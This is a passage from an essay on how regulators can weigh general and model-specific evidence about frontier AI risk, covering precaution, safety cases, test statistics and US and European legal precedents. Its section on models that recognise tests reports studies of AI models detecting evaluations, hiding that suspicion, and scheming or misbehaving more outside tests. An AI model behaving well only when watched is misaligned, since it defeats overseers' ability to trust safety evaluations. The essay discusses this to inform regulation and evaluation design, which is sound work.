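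Defenders also deny that the dangers of acting and waiting are usually equal. Steel looked at cases of supposedly excessive precaution as well as cases of fatal delay, which partly supplies the count of false alarms missing from Casper and colleagues' examples. He found that many of the supposed excesses involved no regulation, and that most of the rest involved mild measures that were easy to reverse, such as the United States' warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. This supports acting early with mild measures much more than it supports bans, whose harms can be hard to see because nobody can count the people an abandoned invention would have saved.

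### Disasters that anybody can imagine

If a loss is large enough, cost-benefit analysis can justify a restriction even when the probability is tiny. If we count human extinction as a loss of $1,000 trillion, the ban in the example would be worthwhile if the chance of extinction were 1 in 160,000. Nobody can estimate probabilities that accurately, so a regulator could justify almost any ban by imagining a sufficiently terrible disaster. Critics compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, however unlikely it is that he exists.

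Bengio answers that 5% is not a tiny probability and that losses don't have to be infinite to be unacceptable. He also says that expert surveys alone are not enough to drive policy. The 5% is the chance of extinction from all future AI, so a regulator can't weigh it against the losses from banning one company's next model. The regulator has to use either the much smaller risk from that model or the much larger losses from restricting all models.

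When there is no agreed probability, defenders of precaution usually require that a threat be minimally plausible. Gardiner requires the outcomes to be realistic. David Resnik, another philosopher, says there must be scientific arguments for taking a threat seriously, and suggests judging those arguments by criteria such as coherence, precision, precedent and how much they explain. The threat of a model helping an amateur make a pathogen would meet this condition, because we know that pathogens kill people, models can explain laboratory procedures and some people want to commit mass murder. The threat of a model attracting hostile aliens would not, because nobody can describe how that would happen.

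General evidence can satisfy the condition, since scientists can explain how models of a certain kind could cause harm before anybody has tested a particular one. But showing only that a risk isn't zero doesn't satisfy it. Druzin and colleagues start from a general agreement that the risk of extinction from AI is "non-zero", which is also true of the risk from the hostile aliens. Their argument is stronger when they cite rulings that require plausible signs of danger.

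It is still unclear how plausible a threat has to be. Resnik says that a threat can be plausible even if we think it is almost impossible, so his condition doesn't exclude very improbable disasters. A regulator could exclude them by setting a minimum probability, say one in a thousand, but it would then need the kind of estimate that precaution was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Whether precaution adds anything to cost-benefit analysis

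The more reasonable a version of the precautionary principle is, the more it looks like ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Osimani (2013), in *An Epistemic Analysis of the Precautionary Principle*, thinks this is how it should be. She discusses the German rules that followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a tranquilliser caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Under the older approach, regulators ignored a suspected side effect until scientists had proved that the drug caused it. Under the newer one, they also count suspected harms, but give less weight to those the drug is less likely to cause.

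In Osimani's example, a drug is worth 100 to patients if it doesn't cause a newly suspected side effect and 60 if it does. Without the drug, patients are at 70. If *x* is the probability that the drug causes the side effect, regulators should withdraw it when

70 > 60*x* + 100(1 − *x*),

which means when *x* is above 75%. This is hardly a timid rule, and there is nothing irrational about it. A regulator that waits for proof is in effect treating *x* as zero until the day it becomes one. People who want governments to ignore an AI danger until somebody proves it make the same mistake. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, similarly argues that the weak forms of these two principles are compatible. Both require regulators to take full account of the costs of their mistakes, including the mistake of blocking something useful.

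Osimani's method still needs a value for *x*. The philosopher Greg Bognar suggests that when we have no probabilities, we should treat the possibilities as equally likely and do the usual calculation, which he thinks gives the same answers as Gardiner's restricted version of maximin. But there is more than one way to do this. If every value of *p* from 0.01% to 10% is equally likely, the average is about 5%. If the chances are instead spread evenly across orders of magnitude, so that *p* is as likely to be between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 1% and 10%, the average is about 1.4%. Testing is the best choice on both averages. But if the ban cost $2 billion instead of $5 billion, the ban would be the best choice on the first average and testing on the second, and the regulator would have no evidence for choosing between the averages.

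## The case for making developers prove safety

A regulator that can't settle on a probability of disaster can require the developer to help narrow the range. On this view, general evidence only has to be worrying enough to shift the burden of proof to the developer, which must then show that its own model is safe. The evidence doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. The base rate therefore has to establish less than in Gatecrasher, where it alone has to prove the case against John.

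Shifting the burden of proof can mean shifting only the duty to produce some evidence (the burden of production) or also the duty to convince the decision-maker (the burden of persuasion). If the 99% figure shifted only the burden of production to John, he could meet it by testifying that he bought a ticket, and the organisers would then have to persuade the court that he was lying. If it also shifted the burden of persuasion, his testimony would be enough only if the court thought it was probably true.

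For an AI developer, the burden of production might mean running certain tests and giving the regulator the results. If the results are inconclusive, the developer can still release the model, because the regulator must show that it is dangerous. If the developer has the burden of persuasion, the same results keep the model off the market. The EU's AI Act attaches a rebuttable presumption to models trained with a very large amount of computation, whereas licensing bills usually put the burden of persuasion on the developer.

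### Why the developer should carry the burden

Buhl, Sett and colleagues argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that developers should work out how to make their systems safe because they tend to have more information, money and expertise than regulators. Some of what developers know is hard to pass on, even if the law requires them to share it. A developer also has the model, the computers to run it and the staff who trained it, so it can run an extra test for less money than a government agency starting from nothing. Since developers create the risk and collect the revenue, it seems fair for them to pay to find out how large the risk is.

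The burden of proof also affects how much evidence there is, because a developer that has to prove safety gains nothing by failing to look for danger. Carpenter and Ezell describe economic models in which companies test their products more because the regulator demands stronger evidence than they would demand of themselves. A company that expects to bring more products to the same regulator also has a reason to keep that regulator's trust.

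Most of this doesn't apply to John, who knows whether he paid but has no ticket stub, or to the DES manufacturers, which couldn't trace their own pills. Burden-shifting is therefore easier to defend for AI developers than for either of them, but only for dangers they can investigate. If no existing test would detect a danger, a developer can't prove that the danger is absent, much as John can't prove that he paid.

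The developer's knowledge also lets it choose what to report. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. She wants independent bodies to keep their own test questions secret and check whether a developer's tests can support its claims.

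### The example of drug approval

American drug regulation began with the burden of persuasion on the government. Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, officials could inspect and remove drugs already on the market. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and amendments in 1962 required companies to prove that a drug worked. Today a company tests a new molecule on animals, then on healthy people, then on patients, and submits the results in an enormous dossier. It can't sell the drug until the regulator approves it. The regulator needs no evidence against that particular molecule, because the company carries the burden of persuasion for every new drug.

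Carpenter and Ezell think this system depends on conditions that frontier AI may not meet. A drug regulator can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. An AI model is much easier to change, since other companies can train it further or connect it to new tools. It isn't clear when the altered model becomes a new product that needs its own approval, or how far tests of the original still apply.

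Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, and researchers have established ways to measure the damage and estimate how often it will occur. Nobody has a comparable list of dangers for frontier AI, and testers tend to check scenarios that somebody has already imagined. Financial regulators had the same problem before the 2008 crisis, when their stress tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

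The timing of approval is another difficulty. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, but somebody could steal an AI model that its developer had decided not to release. A regulator might therefore have to approve a model's training as well as its release, and it would have to know that the training was happening. Clinical trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals, doctors and funding agencies, whereas a developer can do much of its work in private, although the computing power it needs may reveal it. Even drug companies don't always complete the follow-up studies they commit to. Five years after the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved a group of new drugs in 2008, their makers had completed only 26 of the 85 studies.

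Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of drug-style approval for AI. Drug approval took most of a century to develop, and they think regulators could learn what they need to know from lighter rules for AI, unless a catastrophe comes first. The lack of agreed measurements matters most for the burden of proof, because a developer can't persuade a regulator that a model is safe unless both accept that some possible result would show it. But the difficulty of observing developers is a good reason to impose a burden of production, since the reports would give the regulator information it can't observe directly.

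### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer chooses the tests and has to make the argument, and reviewers assume the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them. Safety cases spread through industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s made people doubt that following design rules was enough. In nuclear power, for example, a regulator may have to approve a safety case before licensing a plant.

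Buhl and colleagues sketch what a safety case for an AI model might look like. The case begins with its *scope*: which model it covers, who can use it and with what safeguards. In their example, anybody with a free online account can use the model. The *objective* defines "safe enough", for instance as less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year that the model causes an event with at least a thousand deaths. The *argument* is the reasoning that the model meets the objective, and the *evidence* supports each step. The developer might argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event even if it tried. As evidence, it could submit test results, reports from outside experts who attacked the model, and specialists' advice about which abilities would be dangerous. It would also allow for about a year of improvements in the tools and prompts people use with the model. Once improvements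 went further than that, it would have to prepare a new case.

A developer can't argue that a model is unable to cause harm if the model has dangerous abilities. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls this an inability argument and rates it as scaling poorly, because a system that could automate half of all intellectual tasks would probably have some of those abilities. Its developer would instead have to argue that safeguards prevent the harm, that the model reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have checked it. Buhl and colleagues say no well-established methods exist yet for supporting any of these arguments.

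Buhl and colleagues think regulators could start by requiring developers to submit safety cases, even if regulators had no power to block a release. This would impose something close to a burden of production. Regulators would learn how to review the cases and could get stronger powers later if there was evidence that future models posed serious risks. Whether to shift the burden, and how much of it, would then depend on general evidence.

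Critics of safety cases in other industries say they can create a false sense of security. Few studies have measured whether safety cases work, and an inexperienced reviewer may be persuaded just because an argument is well written. One remedy is to pay someone else to write a "risk case" for the opposite conclusion. A developer should also revise its case when new evidence appears. When Anthropic assessed its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models in 2026, it described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

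### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a developer runs a model through a test *n* times and it never does anything dangerous. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

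*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Three hundred trials without a failure exclude only failure rates above about 1%. To exclude rates above one in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 clean trials, and for one in 100,000 it needs about 300,000. To support the objective in Buhl and colleagues' example from trial counts alone, a developer would need about 30 million clean trials, each equivalent to a year of public use.

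Medical researchers use the same rule. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases of a side effect doesn't show that a treatment is free of it, and recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked. With AI, the trials are often less independent than they appear, because testers write many versions of the same few requests. Kaur gives an example in which requests come in groups of 25 and the model's responses within each group are only slightly correlated, which still reduces the effective number of trials by a factor of 3.4. A set of 520 requests would then count as about 150 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%. The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test, unless you assume that the model treats other requests similarly.

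A clean record is still good evidence about common failures. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model fails 1% of the time with the hypothesis that it fails 0.5% of the time. A run of 520 trials without a failure shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same run shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

Testing by expert attackers can provide stronger evidence of safety than a fixed list of requests. Suppose the attackers would break 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones. If they fail to break a model, the odds that it is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 requests to achieve the same reduction in the 0.1% example. But if the attackers would also break 85% of safe models, their failure to break a model is only weak evidence that it is safe. Kaur points out that developers usually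 report only how often an attack succeeds, so a regulator can't tell whether the attack mostly breaks dangerous models or breaks safe ones almost as often.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, treats this question as a statistical test. A regulator chooses the highest acceptable rate at which a model can succeed at a dangerous task. The developer may call the ability absent only if the test results would be improbable for a model that succeeded at that rate or higher. If the ability really is absent, checking the results after each trial and stopping once they are clear enough can reduce the number of trials by up to 40% on average. A developer that tests for several abilities has to meet a stricter standard, since each test is another chance to pass by luck. With a simple correction for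 ten abilities, excluding a 1% success rate takes about 530 trials without a success for each ability, up from about 300. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited reports of missing abilities had used too few trials to support the policy claims made with them.

This kind of test puts the burden of proof on the developer because it starts by assuming that the model has the ability. Many experiments instead start by assuming that a model makes no difference. In the earlier example of a dangerous laboratory procedure, five of a hundred amateurs succeeded without AI and eight with it. The difference could easily be luck, so a researcher who assumes the model is harmless will report no significant effect. But the results are also compatible with an increase of eight percentage points, which means they can't clear the model if the researcher assumes it is dangerous. *Evaluating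 Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends larger experiments and "equivalence tests", which require the researcher to show that any effect is too small to matter.

### Combining a base rate with a test

General and case-specific evidence are often presented as alternatives, but a regulator needs both to interpret a test. Suppose that 10% of frontier models are dangerous, and that a test passes 20% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones. Out of a thousand models, a hundred are dangerous and twenty of those pass. Of the 900 safe models, 855 pass. The probability that a model is dangerous after passing is therefore

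20 / (20 + 855) ≈ 2.3%.

The 10% chance of danger comes from the base rate, and a pass on the test reduces it to 2.3%. If the base rate were 50%, a pass on the same test would leave a 17% chance of danger. A regulator that demands tests because it distrusts base rates will therefore still need at least a rough estimate of the base rate to interpret a pass.

Whether 2.3% is low enough depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to block a safe one. If it is nine times worse, the legal probabilists' threshold is 10%, and passing the test is enough. If it is ninety-nine times worse, the threshold is 1%, and the developer needs more evidence. A second test as good as the first would lower the probability to about 0.5%, as long as dangerous models that passed the first test were no more likely than other dangerous models to pass the second.

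The test also removes most of the unfairness that makes Gatecrasher troubling. If the regulator relied on the base rate alone, it would have to treat all thousand models alike. With the test, 855 of the 900 safe models pass. The other 45 make up about a third of the 125 models that fail, and their developers have grounds for complaint. But their complaint is about the accuracy of a test of their own models, and they could perhaps rebut the result with a better test.

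### Models that recognise tests

The calculation assumes that a dangerous model will pass only 20% of the time, but more will pass if some can recognise a test and behave well until it is over. If half of them can do this every time and the other half still pass 20% of the time, the pass rate for dangerous models rises to 60%, and the chance that a model that passes is dangerous rises from 2.3% to 6.6%.

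| Base rate of dangerous models | Chance of danger after a pass | After a pass, if half of dangerous models recognise the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| 50% | 17% | 39% |

Evidence from 2026 suggests that models' ability to recognise tests is a real problem, though nobody knows how large it is. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic research that found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in one coding test and 16% in another, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Anthropic also reports that its Mythos 5 model doesn't always write down its suspicion that it is being tested, so reading the model's reasoning won't catch every case. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the testing organisation Apollo Research saw so much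 test recognition in one Claude model that it decided its tests couldn't give reliable evidence about the model's real behaviour.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, one model acted unsafely in 24% of the dangerous tasks where its written reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. But the two groups of tasks may have differed in other ways. Researchers have tried to settle this by adding or removing the suspicious reasoning. In an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo, suppressing this reasoning increased covert misbehaviour. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another study in which such changes had at most small effects on models that anybody can download.

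When a model can recognize tests, evidence that it is safe weakens more than evidence that it is dangerous. A model that explains how to make a weapon during a test has that ability whether or not it suspected a test, but a good result can mislead. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer says the rate in ordinary use is below 10%. If the test setting suppresses scheming by twenty percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%. Even an honest developer with a safe model therefore has to show that its good results would hold outside tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest running the same tasks in settings that look like tests and in settings that look like ordinary use, then limiting the safety claim to what both sets of results support. This helps only if the model can't tell that the second setting is also a test.

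### When the burden amounts to a ban

A burden of proof that no developer can meet is in effect a ban. Buhl and colleagues more or less accept this for the most advanced models. They say developers shouldn't deploy such a model until they can produce an adequate safety case, even though this may require research breakthroughs. The burden could also become a ban as models improve, even if the law doesn't change. A developer could easily show that a model as weak as GPT-2 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe because it lacks the ability. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that confidence in such inability arguments should fall as test results approach the level at which a model would be dangerous. A rule that developers can satisfy today with a few weeks of tests might prohibit a later generation of models, including the safe ones.

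One way to tell a burden of proof from a ban is to ask how many safe models could meet it. In the example above, 95% could. Suppose the regulator instead adopted a harder test that passed 5% of safe models and 1% of dangerous ones. Of the thousand models, 45 safe ones and one dangerous one would reach the public, and the other 855 safe models would not. This would prohibit nearly the whole class, as the strong precautionary principle does when nobody can demonstrate safety. The regulator would then need general evidence strong enough to justify that prohibition, even if the measure were called a burden of proof.

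A regulator can often avoid this by asking developers to prove less. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a developer could make its case for particular applications instead of general release. A developer that can't show a model is safe for the general public might still be able to show that it is safe for a few dozen hospitals. The regulator could also compare the model with what people already use, as developers of self-driving cars do when they argue that a car is at least as safe as a human driver.

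None of this helps much with dangers that are too rare to test for. Kaur calculates that once the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 trials without a failure can't halve the odds that the rate is twice what it should be. She thinks regulators in such cases should ask for other kinds of evidence instead of larger tests, which might include studies of a model's internal workings. If that evidence doesn't exist either, the developer can still meet a burden of production by reporting everything it tried. The regulator would then have to decide whether the remaining risk justified a prohibition, and defend that decision on grounds other than the developer's failure to provide proof that nobody could provide.

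## Whether regulating is more like making a rule or judging a case

In Gatecrasher, John objects that a court would conclude he had cheated, knowing only that most people around him had. A legislature that requires every frontier developer to test its models draws no such conclusion about any of them. If this difference matters enough, the objections to bare statistics don't apply to safety rules, and much of the legal debate is irrelevant to AI.

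Enoch and colleagues give this idea some support. They say relying on statistics doesn't even raise an initial suspicion in some contexts, and suggest these may include decisions about "certain precautions to prevent harm". They also think it is plainly rational to avoid the sandwiches at a deli with a questionable record, whether or not you can know that today's are bad. But they think the puzzle can arise in public policy, so they don't exempt regulation as a whole. Whether it arises for a particular measure seems to depend on what the government has to conclude before taking that measure.

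### Why a rule may escape the paradox

To hold John liable, a court has to infer a fact about John from a fact about the crowd. A legislature can justify a testing rule without that kind of inference. It needs to show that models of a certain kind carry a serious risk and that testing them is worth the cost. Both claims are about the class of models, so how often models in that class are dangerous is direct evidence of the risk.

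Rules also do better on sensitivity. Suppose half of all models above some amount of computation had turned out to be dangerous, and a legislature therefore required tests for models above that threshold. If such models had generally been safe, the record would have been different and the legislature probably wouldn't have passed the rule. Applying the rule doesn't raise a problem either, because the regulator only has to check how much computation a developer used, without finding that its model is dangerous.

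In their later paper, Enoch and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Rawls to distinguish designing a legal system from deciding a single case within it. They argue that a designer should not sacrifice accuracy for knowledge, but they are less sure that this holds for a conscientious judge or juror, for whom things may be "importantly different". Although they are discussing rules of evidence, a legislature deciding which models need tests is also a designer, and can judge its rule by how well it works across all the models it covers. An official deciding whether one model is dangerous is more like the juror.

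### Turning a verdict into a rule

A government shouldn't be able to escape the objection just by making a rule instead of judging a case. Suppose the stadium's organisers lose their case against John, then persuade the city council to pass a rule that everybody who attended that day owes the price of a ticket. Nobody is accusing John of anything anymore, and the organisers only have to prove that he was there. But if he bought a ticket, he still has to pay twice because of what other people did.

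A rule announced before the event is different. If the council requires spectators to keep their ticket stubs and charges anyone who can't produce one, John can buy a ticket, keep the stub and owe nothing more. An inspector who finds him without a stub has case-specific evidence that he broke the rule. Schauer and Zeckhauser's example of the cash-reporting form works the same way. A traveller who fails to file the form can be punished for that without proof that he deals in drugs.

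A rule answers John's complaint only if people know about it in advance and can comply without an unreasonable burden. A duty to test gives developers that chance. A ban on models above a certain size gives them much less of one, because a developer has to stay under the limit however carefully it would handle a larger model.

A rule can also cover so few companies that it resembles a judgment. A law could name five AI companies, or it could set a computation threshold that only those five exceed. Under the threshold, a sixth company becomes subject to the law as soon as it trains a large enough model, and one of the five can leave by giving up such models. Neither can happen if the law names the five, and people would naturally ask what those companies did to deserve it. The US Constitution forbids legislatures to punish named people without a trial, and many state constitutions restrict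 laws that single out particular people or companies when a general law would do. The distinction is imperfect, since lawmakers can choose a threshold because they already know who will exceed it.

### Two tax disputes in Denver

American lawyers usually trace the line between rules and judgments to two disputes about property taxes in Denver. In the first, the city paved a street and its board of public works divided the cost among the adjoining lots. The owners had thirty days to object in writing. They filed eleven objections, including that lots charged the same amount had not benefited equally. The city council then met without telling them, declared that nobody had objected to how the board divided the cost, and confirmed the charges.

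In *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908), Justice Moody held for the US Supreme Court that the charges were void. The owners had a right to support their objections with argument, "however brief", and if necessary with proof, "however informal". But the city didn't have to hear them before deciding to pave the street.

The second dispute began when state officials raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. A company that owned real estate there objected that it had had no chance to be heard, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915). Justice Holmes admitted that the increase might be unjust to an owner whose property was already valued at its full worth. But he thought it impractical to give everyone a direct voice when a rule applies to "more than a few people". He wrote that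 legislatures pass general laws that harm people, "sometimes to the point of ruin", without hearing each of them first, and that their protection is their political power over the lawmakers. Holmes, who had dissented in *Londoner*, said that case had involved a small number of people who were "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds".

The owner whose property was already valued correctly is in much the same position as the developer of a harmless model. But not all of Holmes's reasons for ruling against that owner apply to AI. A regulator could hear five AI companies in a week, whereas nobody could have heard every property owner in Denver. Holmes also assumed that owners whose property had been valued at a different rate from their neighbours' had already had a chance to appeal, when officials could have corrected individual mistakes. The political process, though,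 probably protects large AI companies better than it did most landowners in Denver.

*Londoner* involved a few people and individual grounds, and *Bi-Metallic* involved many people and general grounds. A computation threshold that covers five developers affects only a few but rests on general grounds, so neither case settles what the developers are owed. The grounds seem to matter more than the number, because an individual hearing is most useful when the person has something to add about their own situation. If the legislature regulates because models of this size can help amateurs make pathogens, developers can dispute that in a public consultation like everyone else. If it regulates because one developer's safeguards are poor, that developer has the records that might show otherwise and should have a chance to produce them.

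### Settling the general question once

Many decisions about a single developer would involve both general and individual questions, as decisions about American disability benefits do. The U.S. Supreme Court considered how officials should handle this mix in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid, applied for benefits in 1979 because of a back condition and high blood pressure. To qualify, she had to be unable to do her old job or any other substantial work that existed in the national economy.

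An administrative judge heard evidence about Campbell herself. He found that she was 52, had a limited education, had done only unskilled work and could still do "light work". He then decided whether there were jobs for such a person by consulting published guidelines, which listed the answer for each combination of physical ability, age, education and experience. Before 1978, experts had testified about this at individual hearings, and critics complained that similar claimants were treated inconsistently. By 1981 the agency was receiving about 2.3 million claims a year, and more than 250,000 of them needed a hearing.

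The court upheld the guidelines. Which jobs exist in the country doesn't depend on any facts about Campbell, so the agency could settle that question once, as fairly as it could case by case. The court relied on two safeguards. People must have a fair chance to test the facts behind such a rule when an agency makes it, and claimants could still present evidence that these guidelines didn't fit them.

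An AI regulator could similarly decide once whether models with a certain ability help amateurs carry out dangerous laboratory procedures, and then hear each developer only about its own model and safeguards. The rebuttable presumption in the EU's AI Act has roughly this structure. The comparison is weaker where the general question is harder to answer, because officials can't count the disasters that future models will cause the way they can count jobs. If a regulator wrote a doubtful forecast into its guidelines, developers might have to accept it at every later hearing.

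Campbell later reapplied, and officials found her disabled as of January 1981. Justice Brennan pointed out that the new decision seemed to rest on similar evidence, plus severe emotional problems that the first judge had never explored. Campbell had said several times at the first hearing that she couldn't lift things, but the judge never asked how much she could lift, although light work can involve lifting twenty pounds. The mistakes Brennan identified were in the case-specific part of the decision, not in the guidelines. A regulator that examines one AI model carelessly could do worse than one that relies on a well-tested general finding.

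### How much the general evidence must show

A legislature or agency making a rule still needs evidence of danger, and judges have had to say how much. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered lead in petrol. Congress had let the EPA restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health", and the agency ordered refiners to reduce lead over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. Additive manufacturers argued that the EPA first had to prove actual harm caused by their additives alone.

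It was practically impossible to prove that lead from petrol alone had harmed people. They also absorb lead from food, some children eat old paint, and lead in the blood has the same effect whatever its source. The court decided by five votes to four that the EPA didn't need this proof. A hurricane can endanger a town without damaging it, so a law about danger allows officials to act before anybody is hurt. The EPA only had to find a "significant risk of harm", and it could consider what petrol added to the lead people absorbed from other sources.

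This last point helps when each AI model in a series adds only a little marginal risk. Under the reasoning in *Ethyl*, a regulator could consider the models' combined effect if the law it was applying allowed that.

The decision was close. A panel of the same court had earlier voted two to one to set the rules aside, and Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) remarked on how deeply the judges in the final ruling disagreed. The EPA also had firmer evidence than regulators have for the worst dangers of AI. The manufacturers essentially accepted that lead is toxic in high concentrations and that petrol engines produced about 90% of the lead in the air. And the EPA had exposed its reasoning to criticism. It published three successive reports on lead and health, held hearings in three cities, and changed its analysis after concluding that it couldn't identify precisely how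 much airborne lead was dangerous. By contrast, the Cato Institute complained that the government published no expert assessment to support its order against Fable 5.

In 1980 the US Supreme Court restricted precautionary regulation in a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The federal workplace safety agency had cut the permitted level in air from ten parts per million to one, on the assumption that no level was safe. The court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens, in the leading opinion, said the agency first had to show that the existing level more likely than not posed a significant risk. He thought a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. He said the agency didn't need scientific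 certainty and could lean towards caution when it interpreted the evidence.

Stevens's test involves two probabilities, the size of the risk and the chance that the risk is at least that large. Take the earlier example in which the probability of an AI disaster, *p*, could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%, with the chances spread evenly across orders of magnitude. There is then a one-third chance that *p* is between 0.01% and 0.1%, a one-third chance that it is between 0.1% and 1%, and a one-third chance that it is between 1% and 10%. If a risk of 0.1% is significant, the regulator passes the test, because

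P(*p* ≥ 0.1%) = 2/3 > 1/2.

If only a risk of 1% or more is significant, the probability falls to 1/3 and the regulator fails Stevens's test. But the average value of *p* is about 1.4% in both cases, so a cost-benefit analyst would recommend the same policy. A regulator could therefore fail the test even when the expected loss from doing nothing was enormous.

His figures shouldn't be applied to AI without adjustment. They describe one person's chance of dying, and a much smaller chance of a disaster that kills thousands could reasonably count as significant. He was also interpreting a workplace safety law, and a legislature could choose a different test for AI.

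A European court reached a similar compromise in 2002, when the drug company Pfizer challenged a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to promote growth. The EU feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people. The court upheld the ban, ruling that the EU didn't have to wait for conclusive proof but couldn't act on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning a conjecture without scientific support. The EU could depart from its scientific advisers, who had seen no immediate danger, if it gave scientific reasons of comparable quality. The court's test resembles the philosophers' requirement that a threat be minimally plausible, but it also requires the regulator to show its evidence.

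Pfizer was the world's only producer of virginiamycin. The EU's ban on it was a general regulation, but the court accepted that it concerned Pfizer individually and let the company challenge it. To justify the ban, though, the EU needed only scientific support for the danger, not the proof a criminal court would require.

German law applies a similar standard to individual medicines. Osimani traces it to a 1970 thalidomide decision, in which a court in Aachen held that the drug company must bear the risk while scientists are still investigating a suspected danger. Since 1976, German law has banned medicines on a "well-founded suspicion" that they do more harm than is tolerable. A weaker suspicion is enough when the possible harm is more serious, but it must be about that particular medicine. If a government singles out one AI model, its developer could similarly insist on evidence about that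 model, but not on proof.

### Whether a company can complain of unfairness

Some objections to bare statistics are really about how to treat people. Enoch and colleagues consider the idea that we should blame somebody only if we know what they did. If some legal findings express blame, perhaps courts should make them only with that knowledge. Enoch and colleagues doubt that anybody can fill in the details of this argument convincingly. Even if it succeeds, it applies mainly to convictions. A government that orders every developer to test its models isn't blaming them, any more than airport staff blame passengers when they scan their bags. An order to withdraw one model is harder to separate from blame, because customers and investors may take it as an accusation even if officials call it a precaution.

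John might also say that a court should judge him by his own choices and not punish him for belonging to a crowd. Enoch and colleagues reject the point about punishment, because a court that convicts John punishes him for gatecrashing, whatever evidence it relies on. The point about choices has more force, because John decides for himself whether to buy a ticket, and his decision may be quite unlike his neighbours'. A company makes choices too, but it has no feelings or private life. Enoch and colleagues point out that the important choices in Blue Bus are mostly economic, such as what precautions to take and how long to let drivers drive.

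A mistaken order against a company can also harm the people behind it. The founder of a small developer may lose her savings, and an engineer may find it harder to get a job after working on a model that the government called dangerous. We should count these harms, but they aren't yet reasons to think that the company has the same claim as John to be judged as an individual. If a prosecutor charges one of the company's managers, however, the defendant is a person, and everything that philosophers say on John's behalf applies to her.

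A company can still have a right to a hearing. The claimant in *Bi-Metallic* was a company, and Holmes didn't suggest that this weakened its claim. The owners who objected in *Londoner* included firms, and they argued in part that the city had charged particular lots more than the paving was worth to them. That objection concerns accuracy, not dignity. A developer can ask for a chance to correct mistakes about its model for the same reason. It can also ask the government to treat it no worse than a competitor with a similar model. Neither request gives it a reason to object to general evidence as such.

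### Where the five measures fall

The five measures differ in what officials have to establish about a particular developer or model.

| Measure | What officials have to establish | Closer to a rule or a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer is in the class that has to report | Rule |
| Compulsory testing | The model is in the class that needs tests | Rule, unless officials single out one model |
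| Approval before release | Whether this model meets the standard | The duty to apply is a rule, but each decision is a judgment |
| Prohibition | For a whole class, that the model belongs to it; for one model, that this model is too dangerous | Rule for a class, close to a verdict for one model |
| Punishment or damages | This developer broke a duty or caused a harm | Verdict |

Approval falls between making a rule and judging a case because it involves both. A legislature can use general evidence to justify requiring a licence for every frontier model. When officials refuse a licence for a particular model, they are judging that model, and its developer should be able to respond to their reasons. The developer's position is still weaker than John's, because the developer usually has the burden of proof.

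The order against Fable 5 was close to a verdict in this sense, although it didn't say Anthropic had done anything wrong. Moody required a hearing before the tax became "irrevocably fixed", which suggests that a government could suspend a model in an emergency and hear the developer soon afterwards. To keep the model off the market for longer, the government would need evidence about that model, and the developer would need a chance to answer it.

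A ban on all frontier models is a rule, but it could harm a careful developer far more than most verdicts do. Holmes accepted that general laws could ruin people without giving them individual hearings, so the developer might have no right to one. Whether a measure resembles a rule or a verdict affects what kind of evidence officials need, but the evidence must also be stronger when the measure imposes a heavier burden. The government would therefore need strong evidence for a ban, which burdens developers far more than a duty to file reports does.

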